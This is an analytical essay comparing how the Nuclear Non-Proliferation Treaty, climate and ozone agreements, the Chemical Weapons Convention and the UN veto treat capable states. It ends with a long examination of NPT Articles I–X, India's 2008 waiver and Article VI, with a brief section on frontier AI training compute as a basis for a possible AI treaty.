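# Privilege and Burden: How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Climate Law Treat Capable States, and What an AI Treaty Would Do

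## What separates a privilege from a heavier burden?

Most treaties impose the same duties on every state that joins them. Others divide their parties into groups and treat the groups differently, which lawyers call differentiation. The best-known case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It leaves five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) free to hold weapons that it forbids to all its other parties. By contrast, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the agreements that followed it place heavier duties on the states that have emitted most and can best afford to act.

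The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and climate law both respond to enormous differences in what states can do. The treaty gives the more capable states a freedom that others lack, while climate law gives them heavier duties. The choice matters again because researchers have proposed treaties to restrict the development of the most capable AI systems, which only a few states can build. Anyone drafting such a treaty has to decide whether those few states keep a freedom that the others give up or take on duties that the others don't have. Whether the other states would accept that decision is a separate and perhaps harder question.

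### Equal states, unequal power

States begin as equals in law. The United Nations Charter of 1945 lists "the sovereign equality of all its Members" among its principles. A state is sovereign when no other entity stands above it, and all sovereign states are equal in that respect. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, trace the idea to the European Enlightenment and to the jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and concluded that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as a powerful kingdom.

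This formal equality has nothing to do with wealth or arms, and many states have found it inadequate. Koskenniemi and Kari describe how former colonies, by then a majority in the UN, tried to broaden the meaning of the phrase during the drafting of the Friendly Relations Declaration, the General Assembly's 1970 restatement of the Charter's principles. Delegates from developing states wanted it to include a right to dispose freely of national wealth and natural resources. Western delegates insisted on "juridical equality", and the attempt failed.

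That old dispute matters for differentiated treaties. If equality means identical rules, then both privileges and extra burdens for strong states depart from it. If it means narrowing the actual gap between states, only the privileges do, while the extra burdens serve equality. Two governments can therefore both invoke sovereign equality and reach opposite conclusions about the same clause.

A sovereign state may also do anything it has no duty to avoid. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied this to armaments in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court declined to assess the US claim that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. It held that international law limits a sovereign state's level of armaments only through rules that state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and called this principle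 "valid for all States without exception".

The default has limits, because custom, the unwritten law that grows out of states' consistent practice, can bind a state that never signed a treaty. The ban on aggressive war is one example. Outside such rules, a government needs nobody's permission to build a weapon or a machine, so a treaty that bans one takes away a freedom. The fair way to judge a treaty's terms is therefore to compare them with the world without the treaty. Without the NPT, for example, Ireland would be as legally free as France to build a nuclear bomb.

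### Duty, liberty and power

Arguments about unequal treaties use the word "right" loosely to cover different things, such as a right to hold a weapon, a right to receive aid and a right to block a decision. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed terms to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines these terms in a way that applies easily to states as well as persons.

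A state has a liberty to do something if and only if it has no duty not to do it. The encyclopedia's example is picking up a shell on a beach, which you may do because you have no duty not to. Hohfeld called such a liberty a "privilege", which is awkward here because in treaty politics a privilege is an advantage that others lack. If everyone on the beach may pick up shells, that liberty is not a privilege in the political sense.

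A duty is usually owed to somebody who has a corresponding claim. If an employer has a duty to pay wages, the employee has a claim to them. A liberty doesn't give its holder a claim to anyone's help. If a state is at liberty to build reactors, other states have no claim that it refrain, but they don't have to sell it uranium. States that want help from a treaty therefore have to negotiate for claims to it.

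A power is the ability to change people's duties, claims and liberties. A ship's captain uses one when he orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, because the order creates a new duty. A state has an immunity when others cannot change its legal position. Powers and immunities therefore determine who can change the duties and liberties that govern what a state may do now. Treaties set them out mostly in the clauses on voting and amendment.

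Privilege-based differentiation lets capable states keep a liberty or a power that the treaty denies to other states, while burden-based differentiation gives them duties that other states take on later, in a lighter form, or not at all.

A privilege and a heavier burden are more alike in structure than they look. Whenever a treaty imposes a duty on only some parties, the others keep the matching liberty. A climate treaty that obliges rich states to cut emissions leaves poor states at liberty to go on emitting, and an unfriendly critic can call that liberty a privilege without making a logical error. The two models differ in how they treat strong states, which keep the liberty under the NPT but bear the duty under climate law. Classifying a treaty therefore depends on a judgement about which states count as capable, and such judgements go out of date.

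### Five questions to put to a treaty

Real treaties mix the two kinds, often in the same article. Five questions bring the mixture out.

1. Which states lose freedom compared with having no treaty? States that could never have done the forbidden thing lose little at first, though they may lose a good deal later if they grow richer.
2. Do the capable states keep a permission that others lack? A yes here is the core of a privilege.
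3. Who pays, and who must admit inspectors? A treaty can leave everyone the same liberties on paper and still put all the cost and intrusion on one group.
4. Who controls amendment? A group that can block every change has an immunity, and its other advantages then last as long as it likes.
5. Can a state change category, and does the difference ever end?

The last question tests for grandfathering, the practice of setting a state's entitlement by what it already had when the rule began. A grandfathered category is closed, so no later achievement, good conduct or need will get a state into it. The problem with an open category is that members may outgrow it and prefer to stay. *The Unmaking of Special Rights*, a comparative study of trade, climate and health governance, examines how several global regimes exempted disadvantaged members after decolonisation and then came under pressure to adjust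 the exemptions as Brazil, India and China rose. In these cases, finer distinctions have gradually replaced the single group of "developing countries".

### The veto, chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The clearest privilege in international law is the veto in the UN Security Council. The United Nations Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace, and all UN members agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Five of the Council's fifteen members hold permanent seats, which the Charter assigns by name. Under Article 27, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under the chapter on peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under the chapter on enforcement, which covers sanctions and military action. A permanent member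 can therefore block coercive measures against itself.

In Hohfeld's terms, every UN member has made itself liable to new duties that the Council may impose, and five members have an immunity, because the Council can impose nothing on them without their consent. Most of the remaining answers also suggest a privilege. The Charter cannot be amended unless all five ratify the change. Permanent membership has no entry procedure and no end date, and when the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in the 1960s, all the new seats were elected. The arrangement leans towards a burden only on money, because the General Assembly has charged the permanent members an extra share of peacekeeping costs since 1973.

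Smaller states foresaw this. Koskenniemi and Kari quote a Dutch memorandum of January 1945 complaining that the plan invited small powers to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". Turkey wanted the General Assembly to have the last word on peace and security. Neither objection prevailed, because the great powers would not have joined without their special status, and the other states reluctantly accepted it to have them in the organisation. The Soviet jurist Eugene Korovin argued in 1946 that great powers had always enjoyed privileges, but that these ones served all states because the new rights matched new obligations. That argument may be right, but holders of a privilege have a strong interest in it, so somebody has to check whether they perform the obligations.

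The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all parties from developing, holding or using chemical weapons, with no exception for states that already had them. States with existing stockpiles also had to destroy them within ten years, with a possible five-year extension. They pay for the destruction and, in general, for the international inspectors who verify it. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent, most of it Russian and American.

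So the capable states lost the most freedom, kept no permission that others lacked, and bore most of the cost and intrusion. All parties have equal power over amendments, since a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal. The difference between the groups also ends once a capable state destroys its last chemical weapon and becomes an ordinary party. Destruction took much longer than the drafters planned. The final deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Such delay does less harm under a universal ban than it would under a privilege, because a late state is clearly in breach of a duty with a deadline and can't claim that its weapons were lawful all along.

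The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, treats rich and developing states differently mainly in timing. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the control measures if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year. Rich states stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1996, with small exemptions, and developing states followed by 2010. Since 1990, richer parties have also paid into a fund that covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching.

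Every party to the Montreal Protocol eventually loses the same freedom, but the capable ones lose it first and pay for the others. The category is open because membership depends on a per-person threshold that anyone can look up. Control over the rules is also unusually divided. Since 1990 the parties have been able to tighten the schedules by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, and the result binds everyone. Each group can therefore block the other, whereas only five states hold a veto in the Security Council. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, but the terms of the bargain are not the only reason. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals and restrictions on trade with non-members surely helped.

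### Special responsibilities

In *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) ask why a weak state would ever agree to a category that places it below a strong one, and they examine the question in nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. *Liberal internationalism, the practice of special responsibilities and evolving politics*, an article on the Security Council, defines a responsibility as something for which others hold an actor accountable. A special responsibility belongs only to some states. Bukovansky and colleagues argue that states allot such roles because they have to reconcile two lasting facts, their legal equality and their great material inequality. The roles let unequal states do unequal things without abandoning the principle of equality.

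The main opposing view, which the book associates with the American realist Kenneth Waltz, is that great powers take on special tasks because they are strong, and that what others think of it hardly matters. Realism explains international politics by the distribution of power. *Nuclear proliferation* (2012) examines nuclear weapons because they ought to be the best case for Waltz, and finds that capability was not enough. Expectations about what nuclear and non-nuclear states owed each other were older than the NPT, and came to focus on the treaty's two categories. On this account, a powerful state cannot take on a special responsibility just by announcing it, because the states it addresses have to recognise it.

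The same theory applies differently to climate change. Few governments deny that every state should do something about warming, but states differ in many ways. *Climate change* (2012), the companion chapter, lists several: past contribution to the problem, capacity to respond, income, development needs and vulnerability. The states that did most to cause the harm are often the least exposed to it. The nuclear treaty sorts states by whether they had exploded a device by a certain date, whereas climate negotiators can choose among several criteria, which do not all pick out the same states. A rule that weighs contribution against capacity seems fairer than the cruder test of possession, but it is much easier to dispute.

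Bukovansky and colleagues also defend a standard for who ought to carry such roles. In *The ethics of special responsibilities* (2012), a chapter they call tentative, they expect the justification to vary by field and leave open whether common principles underlie all the cases. Their general rule, which Walt (2013) quotes in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, is that responsibility should go to the actors, states or otherwise, whose capabilities would make the biggest difference to the people most vulnerable to a given risk. They argue that the United States has a duty to act on climate change because its emissions helped cause the problem, it has the means to act, and acting would not impoverish its people.

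Stephen Walt, a realist, was not persuaded that the book's cases support its theory. The United States and Russia may have cut their arsenals out of a sense of special responsibility under the NPT, or to save money and steady their relations, and he argues that the book's evidence cannot distinguish between these motives. He adds that material capability remains the most important single factor in whether a state can even contemplate a special role. He also objects that the book offers no "if–then" statements, so it does not identify when such roles will work. In his view, cooperation is most likely when the strongest states see it as being in their own narrow interest.

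Walt is more convincing about motives. Nothing in the nuclear case rules out self-interest, and an account that fits any behaviour is hard to test. But his objection is about why strong states act, and it doesn't undermine the claim about recognition by weaker states, because a treaty that ranks states needs the signatures of those it ranks lower. They can refuse to sign, or sign and delay complying. States can recognise an arrangement without approving of it, as the grudging acceptance of the veto in 1945 shows, and strong states use the language of responsibility to shift burdens as well as to claim authority. Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Conclusion*, cite Robert Gates, who as US defence secretary appealed to America's global responsibilities while pressing European allies to take over more of the work.

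### Legitimacy and the signs of its loss

The weaker states grant or withhold legitimacy. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck defined legitimacy as a property of a rule or institution that itself pulls those it addresses towards compliance, because they believe that it came into being and operates by generally accepted principles of right process. Franck wanted to explain why states obey international law as often as they do, although there are few police to enforce it. One of his answers was coherence, meaning that states feel a stronger pull to comply with a rule when it treats like cases alike. A coherent rule can still draw distinctions if a principle justifies them. A grandfathering clause is hard to justify in this way because the date on which a state acquired something is a weak principle.

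Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguished two kinds of legitimacy that Franck's definition combines. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. They proposed three standards that an institution should at least roughly meet to be legitimate in the normative sense. It should not persist in serious injustice, it should deliver benefits at least as great as any feasible alternative would, and it should have integrity, meaning that it follows its own stated goals and procedures. Integrity matters most for bargains between unequal states. If the stronger party gained its advantage by making a promise and then goes a long time without keeping it, even states that thought the original deal fair lose confidence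 in the institution.

A legitimacy cost is the support, compliance or joint decisions that a treaty loses because parties think its terms unfair. Opinions are hard to observe and diplomats exaggerate, so conduct is the better evidence. The signs to look for are these:

- refusal to join;
- withdrawal;
- blocked decisions, for example a review conference that ends without an agreed text;
- a rival treaty, which dissatisfied states negotiate among themselves;
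- non-compliance.

Each of these signs has other possible causes. A government that wants a bomb will stay out of the NPT whatever its terms, and may well complain of unfairness because that is easier to defend than admitting it wants one. The complaint is more credible from a state that does not want what the treaty forbids and gains nothing from the dispute. It is also more credible if protest grows when the capable states break a promise and eases when they keep one. Some of the damage is hard to detect, because a state that dislikes the terms may meet all its existing duties and only decline new ones, such as stricter inspections, which would not appear in a list of violations.

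### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model on the frontier in one year is ordinary two years later, whereas a warhead built in 1967 still counts as a nuclear weapon. Developers train a frontier model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

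As a rule of thumb, the total computation used to train today's main type of language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

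Compute appeals to treaty designers because they can estimate it before training begins, and because very large runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. But compute measures capability only roughly. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year, so systems trained at a fixed FLOP threshold gradually become more capable than the treaty's drafters expected.

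American firms, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan that depend on Dutch lithography machines make them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth. A government without chips can still rent computing power abroad, as long as the states that host it allow the sale. Such a government has a liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to train a frontier model, but no claim against anyone for the computing power it needs.

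## What may nuclear-weapon states do that others may not?

The NPT defines its nuclear-weapon states by a date, whereas the UN Charter lists the permanent members of the Security Council by name. Under Article IX.3, they are the states that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The treaty has eleven articles, and nearly every difference in how they treat the parties depends on this definition. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

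Five states qualified. The United States first tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took) in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no government could qualify by testing a bomb after seeing the terms.

### Weapons

Article I bars a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or obtain them. Article II bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from accepting such a transfer, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, or seeking help in making them.

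Article I restricts the five nuclear-weapon states less than Article II restricts a state that might want a bomb, since few governments with nuclear weapons want to give them away. It does constrain alliances, however. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, discusses the long dispute over American bombs in Europe that allied pilots would drop in a war, and calls their legality an intractable problem. But the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so Article I doesn't stop the United States from helping Britain with Trident, the submarine-launched missile that carries British warheads. No clause expressly forbids one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another design a bomb, although the state that accepted the help would breach Article II.

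Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, but any device that can do this is also a bomb. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development. This promise was never carried out, because the technique proved uneconomic and caused radioactive contamination.

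These duties cover only explosives, so non-nuclear-weapon states may still run military reactors. Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and build others with Britain, and Brazil is developing its own. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), in its annual survey of nuclear policy, reports that in 2025 Australia and Brazil were still discussing with international inspectors how to check the fuel.

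### Inspections

Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. Safeguards work much like an audit. A state reports what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors compare the reports with the material itself. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that the agency combines these findings with other information to reach a conclusion about the state.

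Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the agency has the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's territory or under its control. By June 2025 only three of these states had yet to bring one into force, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). By then, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

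The agency inspects some of these states more closely than others. For a growing number of them, its analysts map each route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long it would take. They class a route of two years or less as near-term. The agency checks most often on short routes and on those that involve enriching uranium or separating plutonium from spent fuel. The most technically capable non-nuclear-weapon states therefore carry a heavier burden of inspection than the others, but the five nuclear-weapon states have the lightest burden of all despite being more capable still.

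The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to conclude a safeguards agreement, but each has concluded a voluntary offer agreement. The state offers some of its civil facilities, the International Atomic Energy Agency selects which of them to safeguard, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards on terms set out in the agreement. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, traces these offers to other states' fear that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

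Hiroshima Prefecture lists ten facilities under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states in 2024: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The states offer more facilities than the agency selects. France, for example, had seventeen facilities open to regular inspection, and the agency's inspectors visited three of them, ten times in all. All five states also have additional protocols, but only the American one allows extra access on terms similar to those that non-nuclear-weapon states accept. The French and British protocols allow limited extra access, and the Chinese and Russian ones allow none.

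There is a fair reason to inspect the five so lightly. Safeguards exist to show that civil material isn't going into bombs, and showing this for France is of little use because France may lawfully make bombs from other material. Much of the difference in inspection therefore follows from the difference in who may have nuclear weapons. The commercial inequality doesn't, since the five could open every civil plant to full inspection and still keep all their warheads. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, called on them in 2025 to accept comprehensive safeguards.

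### Reactors, amendments and withdrawal

Article IV applies to all parties alike. It preserves their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they comply with Articles I and II. In Hohfeld's terms, this right is mainly a liberty, which states already had before the treaty. The article's second paragraph comes closer to a claim, because all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. But the paragraph doesn't specify who must supply what to whom.

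Uranium enrichment is the hardest case. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and Article IV neither mentions nor excludes them. In 2025 the United States demanded that Iran abandon enrichment and import its fuel. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites that June, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the law's conditions for resuming cooperation included full recognition of Iran's right to enrich under Article IV. Iran is correct that no article bans enrichment itself. However, Article IV protects only peaceful work, and shortly before the bombing the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had repeatedly failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

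Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to change, and the parties have never amended it. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. A state such as Brazil can therefore veto an amendment while it has a board seat, but only the five hold a permanent veto. An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so no party has to accept new duties it doesn't want. The five can also stop the other parties from amending the treaty among themselves.

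The withdrawal rule is formally the same for every party. Under Article X.1, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. But the effect of leaving differs, because Britain can build warheads as a member, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state must leave before it can lawfully build one. That state's notice must also go to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the vetoes. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, places North Korea's weapons programme in a legal grey area.

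### Does the treaty grant a right to possess?

In early 2007 the British government wanted Parliament to approve new submarines for its Trident missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told a newspaper that the plan set "a bad example" (Johnson 2007). When a Labour MP raised this criticism on 21 February, Prime Minister Tony Blair replied that the NPT "makes it absolutely clear that Britain has the right to possess nuclear weapons". Three weeks later Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett told the Commons that under the treaty the five nuclear-weapon states "could legally possess nuclear weapons". The Commons approved the plan by 409 votes to 161. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blair wins Trident vote after telling UK Parliament* (2007) prints both statements and accuses Blair of misinforming Parliament.

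Blair claimed that the treaty creates a right to possess nuclear weapons. But Beckett's words also fit a weaker view, that possession is lawful simply because the treaty doesn't forbid it to the five nuclear-weapon states.

The treaty's text supports the weaker view. Its articles use the word "right" four times: twice in Article IV, on nuclear energy and the exchange of technology, once in Article VII, on regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of an area, and once in Article X, on withdrawal. None of these is a right to have nuclear weapons. Article I restricts what the five may pass on, which implies that they already have the weapons, and the ban in Article II doesn't apply to them. Their freedom to hold the weapons comes from the default rule, stated by the International Court of Justice in Nicaragua v. United States, that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments.

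A liberty gives less protection than a right that other states have agreed to respect. The other parties to the NPT have not promised to leave Britain's possession of nuclear weapons undisturbed, so they may criticise it, campaign against it or negotiate a ban of their own without breaking their word. Still, Blair's view has some basis, because other states acknowledged the five as a class by signing, and a freedom that nearly every government has acknowledged in writing is politically safer than one that was merely never prohibited.

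The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) has pressed for disarmament since 1998. In *Taking forward nuclear disarmament* (2015), a working paper for that year's review conference, it rejected attempts to assert "a right to indefinite possession of nuclear weapons". In the preparatory talks for the 2026 conference, the coalition objected that programmes to modernise arsenals suggest an intention to keep them indefinitely. At the conference, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) told the nuclear-weapon states that they hold "a particular and special responsibility" to disarm. Ireland (2026), speaking for itself, warned that suggestions of indefinite possession threaten to erode the treaty's effectiveness.

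The coalition objects to "indefinite" possession, so its argument can be right even if Britain breaks no rule today merely by owning a warhead. Blair didn't say in that answer how long the right would last. The treaty's text supports the coalition on this point, because no article gives the five a permanent right to their weapons and the preamble includes "the elimination from national arsenals of nuclear weapons" among its aims. But a preamble only states aims, and any duty to reach them has to come from Article VI, on disarmament negotiations.

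### India and the 2008 waiver

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. That label makes no difference under Article IX.3, and the test came more than seven years after the cut-off. India can therefore join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons and accepting safeguards on all its civil nuclear material. South Africa joined on those terms in 1991 after dismantling six bombs, and in 2015 the New Agenda Coalition urged India, Israel and Pakistan to do the same "promptly and without any conditions". To admit India as a nuclear-weapon state, the parties would have to amend the treaty, and China, India's rival, could block the amendment on its own.

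India never joined the NPT, so it breaches no duty under the treaty by holding nuclear weapons. Its liberty to hold them has the same legal basis as Britain's. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, India was one of 21 states that abstained, as was France, according to a voting list published by the IAEA.

India lacked access to nuclear trade. Article III.2 forbids all parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards, and India counts as such a state for this purpose. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporting states had formed in response to India's test, adopted a stricter rule that required the buyer to have safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The group's guidelines, which the IAEA circulates, make a narrow exception for supplies essential to the safe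 running of existing plants. India couldn't meet the safeguards requirement because it had a weapons programme to protect.

On 6 September 2008 the group lifted the condition for India alone. The members decided by consensus after discussing an American draft, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows them to sell India nuclear fuel, equipment and technology for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, but the group's controls on the most sensitive exports still apply. India had promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones, sign an additional protocol, keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It didn't promise to disarm or to stop making material for bombs.

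India's prime minister welcomed the waiver as the end of a long isolation and a recognition of India's "status as a state with advanced nuclear technology" in his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). That is less than the status of "nuclear-weapon state", which the suppliers had no power to confer. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had opposed the deal, and said that the waiver violated the NPT.

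The charge of illegality is doubtful. The waiver permits sales only to plants under safeguards, which satisfies Article III.2 if the article covers just the exported material and what the buyer makes with it. The critics' argument works only if the article also requires the buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. If every supplier had already read it that way, the 1992 rule would have been unnecessary. But in 1995 the parties to the NPT endorsed full safeguards as a condition of new sales, and the waiver plainly departs from that.

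The complaint of unfairness is stronger. Japan gave up the option of a bomb and accepted inspection of all its civil nuclear material, whereas India gained the same access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons and deciding for itself which plants were civil. Hiroshima Prefecture lists sixteen Indian facilities under safeguards, more than in the five nuclear-weapon states together. But India's additional protocol resembles the Chinese and Russian ones and does not give inspectors extra access. India now has most of the practical advantages of a nuclear-weapon state, though it has no vote on amendments to the treaty. Neither Article I nor Article VI binds it.

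### The five questions applied to the NPT

1. The non-nuclear-weapon states lose the most freedom compared with having no treaty. For most of them the loss was theoretical in 1968, but Sweden and West Germany gave up an option that they could have used. The five lose the freedom to share their weapons or to help others build them.
2. The capable states do keep a permission that others lack, the liberty to hold nuclear weapons.
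3. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states must admit inspectors. Money works the other way, because the IAEA's members fund inspections through dues that depend largely on national wealth, and the United States pays the largest share.
4. The five control amendment permanently, together with whichever other parties sit on the IAEA's board at the time.
5. No state can change category, in either direction. The definition depends on a past explosion, so Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX.3 if it dismantled its last warhead, and Article II would not stop it from building another. The legal category therefore has no end date. Whether the five must nevertheless give up their weapons depends on what they promised in Article VI.

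## Does Article VI require nuclear disarmament?

Article VI, a single sentence of 48 words, is the only article of the NPT about disarmament. Governments disagree over whether it obliges the nuclear-weapon states to give up their weapons or only to negotiate about doing so. Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, from a duty of conduct, which requires it to try in good faith.

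### The wording

Article VI applies to "Each of the Parties to the Treaty", so Ireland has the duty as much as the United States does. The article doesn't mention nuclear-weapon states. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith". "Undertakes" is the usual treaty verb for a binding promise, and Articles I, II and III use it too. Good faith rules out sham talks, but under this wording the parties promise to pursue negotiations, not to give up weapons.

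These negotiations cover "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race, effective measures towards nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on "general and complete disarmament". Such a treaty would abolish all national armed forces except those a state needs to keep order at home. Both superpowers said in the early 1960s that they wanted one.

The phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race. The article sets no date for nuclear disarmament, lists no steps towards it, and leaves open what happens if the negotiations fail or never begin.

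### What the non-aligned states asked for

In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution that envisaged an exchange in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on and the rest would promise not to acquire them. The assembly's Resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965, recorded in its *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), went further. It called for an acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and described the future treaty as a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament.

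A committee of eighteen states, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the details of the treaty in Geneva. In September 1965 the eight members that belonged to neither bloc asked that the treaty be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stocks of nuclear weapons. India and Sweden, among others, went further, proposing that states renounce the bomb only alongside specific measures, such as a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to making material for bombs. Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) and Burma wanted an article requiring disarmament steps.

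They failed. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, a study of the negotiations, recounts that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ruled out any treaty on those terms. Most of the other non-nuclear governments wanted a treaty enough to give way, because they feared a neighbour with a bomb more than an unfair treaty.

On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The following month Jorge Castañeda of Mexico proposed an article under which parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on a list of specific measures. He called this an "imperfect obligation". The superpowers kept the phrase, dropped the list, and included the result as Article VI of their draft of 18 January 1968. Sweden then secured somewhat tighter wording, including the words "at an early date", and the text reached its present form on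 11 March.

Article VI exists because the non-nuclear states had some bargaining power. Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in some of the talks, argues in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that they would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons without a commitment on disarmament. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

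Sweden also tried to make a lack of such progress an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the nuclear powers refused. The non-nuclear states got a review conference every five years instead. British officials planned to tell West Germany that these conferences would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Alva Myrdal, the Swedish ambassador, asked what was supposed to follow if a review found progress unsatisfactory. The treaty does not specify any consequence.

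### Must states negotiate, or succeed?

*Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007) makes the fullest case for a duty of conduct. Christopher Ford was a US official responsible for non-proliferation, so he was also defending his own government's record.

Ford's main argument is that Article VI only requires states to "pursue" negotiations, which they can do in good faith without ever concluding them. The drafters knew how to write firm obligations, since under Article III a non-nuclear-weapon state "undertakes to accept" safeguards. Had they meant that states must conclude negotiations, they could have written that. Ford also cites the US negotiator Gerard Smith, who said the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

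He also argues that an agreement needs at least two willing governments. If France negotiates honestly and Russia refuses, there will be no agreement, and it would be strange to find France in breach.

The International Court of Justice took the opposite view in 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, the court found that Article VI contains "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. It called this a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". All fourteen judges, including the American, British, French, Russian and Chinese ones, voted for a formal conclusion to the same effect. For this reason *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, a commentary on the opinion, treats the conclusion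 as apparent common ground between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

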